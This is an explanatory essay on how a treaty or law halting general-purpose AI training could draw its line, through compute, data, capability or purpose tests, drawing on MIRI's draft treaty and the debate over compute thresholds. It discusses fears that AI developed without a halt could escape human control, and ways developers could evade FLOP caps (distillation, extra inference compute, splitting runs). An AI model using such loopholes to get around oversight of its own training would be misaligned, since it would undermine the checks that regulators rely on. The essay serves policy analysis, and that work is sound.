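# How a halt on AI training could define general-purpose training: compute, data, capability and purpose tests

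## What would a halt on general-purpose training have to separate?

A halt agreement is a treaty or law that stops or caps the training of the most capable AI models, for a time or until developers meet certain conditions. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several since 2023, mostly out of fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. Very few of these proposals would stop all machine learning. They would usually still allow models that forecast weather, read medical scans or steer cars, so inspectors need a rule for deciding which training the agreement covers. That rule is much more developed in some proposals than in others.

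### Training runs and the models they produce

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is a computation that adjusts the parameters. To train a language model, a developer's software gives it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software then calculates which direction to move each parameter to make the actual next word more likely, and moves them all slightly. Large runs repeat these steps over trillions of words.

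Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of additions, multiplications and similar arithmetic steps. Chip speed is measured in operations per second, which has a confusingly similar abbreviation. A realistic working rate for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, a thousand chips would take 10⁷ seconds, just under four months, to complete a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

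Pre-training is the first, large run that creates a model. Post-training is anything that adapts or improves the model later, such as further training on worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Post-training has usually taken much less computation, but it can still change a lot about what a model can do, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can do more of it years later. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore leave out a good deal of the training that changes what models can do.

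A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could draft a contract, translate Finnish, write a computer program and explain a joke. Most of that breadth came from pre-training on a very broad body of text, rather than from training on each task separately. A domain model works in one field or does one job. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence.

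Those two are easy to tell apart, but people disagree about where the general-purpose range begins. Med-PaLM 2 is a harder case. Google built it in 2023 by post-training PaLM 2, a general language model, to answer medical questions. Someone who wants a halt to spare "medical AI" might be thinking of AlphaFold or of Med-PaLM, and an exemption that suits one might not suit the other.

### How halt proposals came to need a definition

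Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They did not say how to measure power. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training computation, so other developers had no figure to stay under. It was also unclear which abilities counted. AlphaFold 2 was already better than GPT-4 at predicting protein shapes, and presumably no signatory wanted to stop the training of its successor.

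In October 2025 FLI published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which, unlike the first, named an end product. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. On paper this exempts every domain model, since a weather model, for example, won't outperform people at everything. But an inspector would have to judge during training, from the chips, code and data, whether the result will be superintelligent.

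A much more detailed attempt came a month later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It aims to postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join later. Scher and colleagues want both countries in from the start because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The draft caps training by FLOP, with room for some narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. They acknowledge that the political will for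 such a treaty does not yet exist.

The choice of measure settles cases that the 2023 letter left open, though not always as its signatories would have liked. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, and it is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics. A pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have allowed R1 if inspectors measured training compute, but stopped it if they compared mathematics scores. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much compute produces dangerous capabilities, so any compute limit they set is a guess with a safety margin.

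### What AI company heads asked of the United Nations

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement includes no measure of that frontier, so outsiders have had to supply one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs "above a specified capability level", but someone still has to specify that level.

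On 23 September 2026, the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Altman wanted international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Altman and Amodei both said their companies would slow the release of new models if they recognised a threat.

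In ABC News' two accounts and BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), neither man names a kind of training run that governments should forbid. Earlier that month, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His one outright prohibition before the Council, on AI-built bioweapons, forbids a use but does not settle which training to allow, since the same model may be able to help design both a pathogen and its vaccine.

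FLI's president asked for more that week. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to halt "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that does the research behind better AI. He also said people can build controllable AI tools that cure diseases and drive scientific discovery. A halt would have to separate these tools from the dangerous capabilities, but he did not define the line between them. US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on the day of the briefing, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), but the White House opposed a halt. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control did not justify pausing development or building new global governance, ABC News reported.

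Whoever writes a definition will have their own interests. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The same suspicion about motive would apply equally to a government with a favoured national laboratory.

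### Two ways to get the line wrong

A definition can be over-inclusive, covering training runs that the agreement means to allow. The first people harmed are those who build and use domain models. A hospital may have to wait for approval of its scan-reading model, a weather service may be stuck with last year's forecasting model, and patients may wait longer for a drug. Most of these people had no part in the race that the agreement is trying to stop. Over-inclusion also gives states that lose useful science a reason to stay out of the agreement or leave it.

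A definition can also be under-inclusive, allowing runs that the agreement is meant to stop. If a model from one of these runs is as dangerous as the drafters fear, it endangers everyone, including people in countries that never signed. A smaller harm is that a company that shut down its own run falls behind a rival that used the loophole, and will be slower to comply next time.

How people weigh one error against the other depends on what they think is at stake. Suppose a given kind of run has probability *p* of producing a model the agreement is meant to stop. Let *L* be the loss if such a model gets through and *B* the benefit lost by blocking a harmless run. Blocking does less expected damage than allowing when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *L* is a hundred times *B*, the break-even value of *p* is about 1 percent.

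Scher and colleagues count human extinction in *L*, which pushes the break-even point close to zero. They therefore favour a conservative limit, while admitting that their treaty gives up beneficial capabilities. Amodei thinks developers who make the right choices can make the risks very small. He also gives *B* a large value. His September essay mentions his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Two people with these views could agree on every fact about a training run and still disagree about whether to block it.

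Nobody has good figures for *p*, and the formula adds up losses that fall on different people. But it does show how a better test would help. Inspectors who can see only that a run is large have to assign the same middling *p* to a large protein model and a large language model. A test that told them apart would lower *p* for the protein model and raise it for the language model, reducing both kinds of error.

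The other common remedy for over-inclusion is a carve-out, an exemption for a named activity that the agreement would otherwise cover. Carve-outs bring back some under-inclusion, because they give a developer who wants to train a general-purpose model a reason to describe it as an exempt one, such as a medical model.

### Four tests, and what they attach to

Drafters can choose from four kinds of test. A compute test covers a training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. A data test covers or exempts a run by its mix of training data, on the theory that broad data make a broad model. A capability test covers a model by what evaluators measure or predict it can do. A purpose test covers or exempts a run by the use its developer declares or its design shows.

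A halt has to specify whether each test applies to the training run, the finished model, or the research behind them. Halt proposals often switch between these implicitly.

A rule on training runs acts earliest. It can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but inspectors have to rely on what they can know in advance, such as planned FLOP, the data and the developer's stated aim. They can only forecast capability at that stage. Anthropic is already taking a voluntary measure of this type by delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, as Parekh reported in *AI* (2026). The delay applies to that one run, regardless of what the resulting model can do.

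Evaluators can measure a finished model's capabilities instead of guessing them, but by then its owner could use it in secret or a thief could steal it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early scheme for frontier developers, has them evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. When one developer finds such a capability in a model, it and the others pause training runs and related research, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

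MIRI argues that better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the amount of computation that a dangerous model requires, so a limit on training runs becomes less effective over time. Its draft therefore restricts some research as well as training. Anthropic has a much milder research rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the race stopped outright, found even the voluntary offer close to worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). A wait of either length restricts what staff may do with a finished model, but they can still start another training run immediately if they do the research without the new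 model's help.

A halt also has to separate general-purpose research from domain research. The restricted areas in MIRI's draft include "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would greatly raise capability or cut the computation required, while research for narrow applications stays legal. Research is harder to classify than a training run because a new algorithm has no FLOP total of its own, and the person who finds it may not know whether the first large model to use it will predict protein shapes or write software.

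## Can a limit on training computation draw the line?

Two draft treaties for a halt, one from 2023 and MIRI's from 2025, rely on a compute test. The reasons given are mostly practical, since anyone who knows the plan for a training run can estimate beforehand how much computation it will use.

### Working out the size of a run

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Making a prediction costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more. That gives a simple estimate:

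training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. A thousand H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about six months to train the larger model and two and a half days to train the smaller one.

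Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. Counting those 37 billion and its 14.8 trillion training tokens gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the figure that Scher and colleagues cite. Counting all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times too high, so a treaty has to specify which parameters count.

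Another check doesn't depend on the developer's description of the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm a total this way without seeing the customer's code or data.

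Heim and Koessler also think training compute is hard to game. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker, but with a given set of methods, less compute generally produces a less capable model. Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as training compute rises. Lower error usually goes with better performance on useful tasks, and better performance usually goes with more potential for harm. But these relationships are only approximate. Models have got worse at a few tasks as they grew, and some abilities have appeared quite suddenly. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute, call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

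Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they settle for FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how to build a "pause button" for AI, adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for. A FLOP limit applies even if nobody has foreseen them.

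### The numbers in the two draft treaties

Article IV of the MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs over 10²² FLOP but within those limits need advance approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither. The 70-billion-parameter run described above would be illegal because it uses about six times the limit, while the 7-billion-parameter run could go ahead with approval.

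To get approval, a developer has to show inspectors its training code, its data and its estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing. They also check that the run uses only methods on a whitelist, which the treaty's technical body maintains. That body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying capabilities.

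The draft's fairly careful counting rule covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Developers count the operations they perform or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. They therefore can't reduce the total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less exact.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because it is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. They expect models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted to leave some room for better algorithms. The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from running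 those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

The 10²² line is meant to leave hobbyists alone, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Monitoring the band above it also lets the technical body check whether models of a fixed size keep improving. If they do, algorithms are getting better despite the treaty, and the body can lower the limits.

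These numbers fit a separate limit on hardware. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone evading the rules could complete a run that required approval, but would probably give up before finishing a prohibited one. The fit is worse for post-training, because the same cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in only 73 days.

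Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with national regulation from 10²¹. Unlike MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models, his proposal forbids possessing and using AI systems above the cap as well as developing them, so GPT-4 would have had to be withdrawn. Miotti also bans human-level AI and superintelligence however much compute their training used, which brings back the problem of recognising them.

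Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting other formats. A developer training in 8-bit arithmetic could argue that each of its operations counts for a quarter, or not at all. Miotti calls his thresholds "imperfect proxies", and his treaty has member states review them at least once a year because dangerous systems will need less computation over time. Scher and colleagues picked 10²⁴ again two years later, so their limit allowed more capable models than Miotti's had.

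### Domain models above the limit

A FLOP total doesn't indicate what a model is for, because the arithmetic is the same whether the numbers represent air pressure or English. The link between compute and capability doesn't help either, since Heim and Koessler claim it only for general-purpose models. They want a threshold to identify the most capable of those models, as the European Union's does, so someone must first decide which models are general-purpose.

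MIRI's draft skips that first decision and applies its limits to all AI. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need refining to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. Domain models can be large enough to cause problems. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

Far more domain models would fall in the monitored band. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, a figure they call optimistic. At the same rate, 10²⁴ FLOP costs $700,000 and 10²² costs $7,000. They see it as an advantage of compute thresholds that small companies and universities fall below them, but that depends on a high threshold. Under MIRI's draft, a European weather service planning a $10,000 training run would need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. A hospital group would have to give inspectors supervised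 access to its patients' scans. The draft has rules against copying or leaking such data, but some hospitals might well decide not to train a model.

The draft allows exemptions for training that a compute limit would restrict unnecessarily. The technical body can authorise specific exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exempt run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or may be presumed approved if it falls in the monitored band. The United States and China can each veto an exemption.

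These carve-outs may work well, but applying them requires a test other than compute. The draft has no criterion for deciding whether a model like Med-PaLM 2 is medical technology. Miotti's treaty avoids that difficulty by having no carve-outs for domain-specific models, so it would prohibit a protein model above the cap.

### How quickly a fixed limit loses its force

Algorithms and training data improve, so the same amount of computation can train a more capable model each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* FLOP will match a run of *C* × *gᵗ* FLOP with today's methods. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would in three years match a run of 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, well above the 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to pass.

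To hold capability steady instead, the treaty would have to divide its limit by 27, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s can perform that much computation in 27 days, so the hardware limit would have to shrink as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about larger sites. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

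The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, who analysed language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training. Most newer estimates are higher, and they vary widely.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then modelled a system's capability as

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

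where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on *k*, and across the three Llama families it ranges from no gain at all to fiftyfold.

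The same model gives a rough estimate of how much a FLOP cap would slow progress if research continued as before. With compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 at the actual frontier. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart on this scale, a gap that would take about three and a half years to cross with compute frozen, compared with about two at the frontier's pace.

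MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and includes post-training. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 per year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the levels are averaged. It forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and settles on about 10 per year, with an interval from 2 to 50, but cautions that the number might be different on another day. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 3, based on the falling price of running models, which is only indirectly related to the cost of training them.

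| Estimate | Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP would match after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study used in MIRI's draft | 3× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10²⁷ |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 8 × 10²⁷ |

All of these rates come from years in which companies kept making their training runs larger, which may matter a great deal. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the historical gains by training small language models with and without various improvements and measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. At small scales, the improvements could account for less than a 100-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

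Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data. If they are right, some of what looked like steady invention came from making runs larger. A cap that stopped runs from growing would stop that part of the gain too, so MIRI's limit would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests.

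That is encouraging for a compute test, but the evidence is thin. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger. The experiments also leave out most improvements in data. Epoch AI's author suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models have kept improving lately without much growth in training compute. A FLOP cap would not stop people from cleaning up their data. A halt might also last decades. Even if the yearly gain were only twofold, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP ten years from now would match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today.

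This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps even more than the steady trend. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. The whitelist helps detect violations of the research ban, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored run is evidence that someone has been doing forbidden research.

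The other response is to keep lowering the limit. With the yearly review Miotti proposes, the limit would be three times too loose by each meeting at the old rate of algorithmic progress, and twenty times too loose at the rate MIRI forecasts. MIRI's draft allows faster changes by letting the director-general change a limit immediately for thirty days if delay would be a security risk, after which the United States and China must approve the change. But each cut makes over-inclusion worse. A limit of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would ban even the 7-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, along with any weather or protein model of the same size. The limit would have been cut because language-model algorithms improved, even though the weather models had become no more dangerous.

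### Getting more capability from a legal run

A developer can build a stronger model under a fixed limit without waiting for better algorithms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to stay below the thresholds in American and European law. Those laws require reports and safety tests, so a company that uses a loophole avoids only those requirements. Companies could gain much more from loopholes under a halt, which would forbid the training itself.

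Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is probably the most important. Because the student model learns from the teacher's answers, it needs much less computation than a model trained from raw text, though the reduction varies. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute.

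Many models above 10²⁴ FLOP are already public, so developers could still use their outputs to train new models by distillation after a halt began. MIRI's draft counts only computation that optimises parameters, so generating a billion sample answers from an old model would add nothing to the new model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume reusing a model can cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten. At the full factor of ten, a distillation run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP would count as 2 × 10²⁴ and be illegal under the draft. The technical body could also leave distillation off its whitelist. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing it, because they see the training data for every run above 10²² FLOP.

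Distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist, because a student model usually ends up no better than its teacher. It is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely than for one meant only to stop the frontier from advancing. There are exceptions, such as a related technique called kickstarting, which allows the student to surpass its teacher.

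A model can also perform better if it uses more computation to answer each question. It can reason at length first, or produce a thousand attempts and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. By that estimate, a legal model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶, at least for someone who could afford the extra computation. In mathematics and programming, more computation per answer could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training computation, but each answer would then take 100,000 to a million times the normal amount.

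*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute rules through chips, likewise lists this among the things current thresholds fail to capture. MIRI's draft leaves it out deliberately. MIRI wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because controlling how people use models would require much more intrusive monitoring. It acknowledges that the reasoning models OpenAI began releasing in 2024 are an early sign that capability may come to depend less on training. The draft's hardware rule helps a little, since running a model a thousand times per question takes many chips, and large clusters have to be in monitored facilities. But the draft allows those facilities to run old models.

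Finally, a developer can split the work into parts, for example by training a model to just below the limit and later continuing under the name of fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have counted it only if the original model was over the threshold.

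Counting all the compute used to make a model would close the gap, but it would also bring in fine-tuning, which people do constantly and which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. Heim and Koessler would therefore count only pre-training, even though they accept that later improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the compute.

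As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it adds up to 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several, and count it after that. They base this threshold on published data about how error falls with compute, from which they calculate that a clearly detectable improvement takes about 14.4 percent more training. The threshold may be too high for a halt, because they acknowledge that one method has produced drastic improvements with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute.

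Article IV of MIRI's draft sets its post-training limit per run and has no rule for adding runs together. Ten successive runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on one model would each be legal, although they total nine times the limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse, but they wouldn't see runs below 10²² FLOP. A clause that added up all training on the same model and its descendants would fix this in principle, but someone would have to keep track of the descendants.

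### A first filter or a ban

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the language model company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that nobody had justified the thresholds in American and European law, that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that vague rules for counting FLOP invite manipulation.

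Her most striking evidence is a list of small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beats Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates her case, because a compute threshold doesn't count parameters. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the formula above they took 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a gap of about fivefold. But MIRI's limit falls between those two figures, so the draft would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one, subject to approval.

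Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. In their view, a compute threshold should be an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. Used this way, a threshold can still work if it catches many harmless models like Falcon, because their developers only have to file a notification and run some tests, which determine what happens next. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude measures with cheap, provisional requirements and saving expensive, final ones for more precise measures.

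I don't see how this defence could cover a ban. A prohibited run never produces a model, so no later test can correct a mistaken prohibition. Heim and Koessler also say that stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, yet MIRI's draft imposes the strictest possible requirement at a threshold a hundred times lower than the executive order's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly rejects using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

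Scher and colleagues could answer that filtering runs by compute and then testing them works only if the tests come in time, and that when extinction is among the possible losses, including too many runs is a less serious mistake than including too few. That justifies a low limit, but it doesn't make FLOP better at identifying dangerous runs. Their monitored band, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because inspectors look at the code, the data and the partly trained model before deciding.

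Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes Hooker's objections seriously as limits on what any chip-based scheme can achieve, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still prefers compute thresholds for a pause, provided regulators can revise them quickly. Participants in the public consultation that accompanied an expert *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally wanted several types of threshold but disagreed about the role of training compute.

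Hooker's alternatives were designed for regulation and would work badly for a halt. She suggests a threshold that changes each year to cover a fixed percentage of new models. As a ban, it would outlaw the top few percent of the models developers wanted to train, however weak those models were. She also suggests replacing FLOP as the sole measure with an index of several performance measures, which evaluators can calculate only once a model exists.

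## Can the training data show whether a run is general-purpose?

An inspector can usually tell a protein model from a language model by looking at the training files, but not from the FLOP total. A protein dataset consists of long strings in an alphabet of about twenty letters, one for each common amino acid. It contains no English, no computer code and no accounts of people making plans. A model that starts from random parameters and trains only on this data has very little from which to learn English, coding or planning. The same is true of a model trained only on radar images or on decades of air pressure readings.

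A data test would use this difference. Inspectors could mostly apply it before the run starts, as they could a compute test. If they have access to the files, as MIRI's draft provides for larger runs, they have to guess less about what the finished model can do.

### What a model can learn from narrow data

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical material from the pre-training text of a series of language models, using medicine as a stand-in for subjects that a developer might not want a model to know. Their largest filtered models were roughly as good at medicine as ordinary models trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute (a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown"). The effect was greater for larger models, which is encouraging for a rule aimed at large runs.

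If the same factor applied to English in a protein model, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would leave the model about as good at English as a language model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The factor might be larger, since the filtered models were still trained on text about neighbouring subjects and a protein model isn't. But Rathi and Radford removed one subject from a broad dataset, so their experiment doesn't show what models learn when they are trained on only one subject, and those are the models a halt would exempt.

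Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, is closer to that case. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The training took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Evo 2 could work out an abstract rule from examples, a skill that researchers had studied almost entirely in models trained on human language. The test used 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it or flipping every bit, with the bits written as randomly chosen DNA letters. After 128 examples of a rule, Evo 2 gave exactly the right answer for a new string more than 40 percent of the time. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with similar compute, got close to 35 percent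 on the same puzzles written in random digits.

Breslow and colleagues call this an existence proof and don't claim that Evo 2 is better at such tasks. The unfamiliar format may have favoured Evo 2, and Qwen's scores rose sharply whenever the puzzles used ordinary 0s and 1s. But a model trained only on DNA still learned something with no particular connection to biology, so narrow data doesn't guarantee that every ability will be narrow. Evo 2 is still a long way from a general-purpose model. It got more than half of these small puzzles wrong, and its training didn't teach it to follow English instructions or write programs.

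### The American threshold for biological data

The clearest legal precedent treated narrow data as a reason for more scrutiny. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to tell the government about large training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models, but only 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

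The lower number reflected danger within biology. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how someone could use a biological model to design a new pathogen or toxin, or to alter a dangerous DNA sequence slightly so that it no longer matches the prohibited sequences that screening software looks for. A model doesn't need to process English to be useful for this, and it doesn't need much compute. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology generally take about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them all.

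A halt on general-purpose training would use the same category for the opposite purpose. Its drafters would want to give a DNA model a higher limit than a language model, or no limit, because they are mainly worried about losing control of systems with broad abilities. If they also worry about engineered pathogens, they need a second rule for biology, because the DNA data that exempts a model from the first rule is a reason for concern under the second.

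The order also rewarded developers for broadening their data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimates that training xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, on a trillion protein tokens took 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the biological threshold. If an American company had repeated the run with 1.1 trillion tokens of web text added, the total would have roughly doubled, to 1.3 × 10²⁴. But biology would have fallen to 48 percent of the data, and the threshold would have risen a thousandfold, to 10²⁶. The company would not have had to report the model, even though it was trained on just as much protein data and could also process English.

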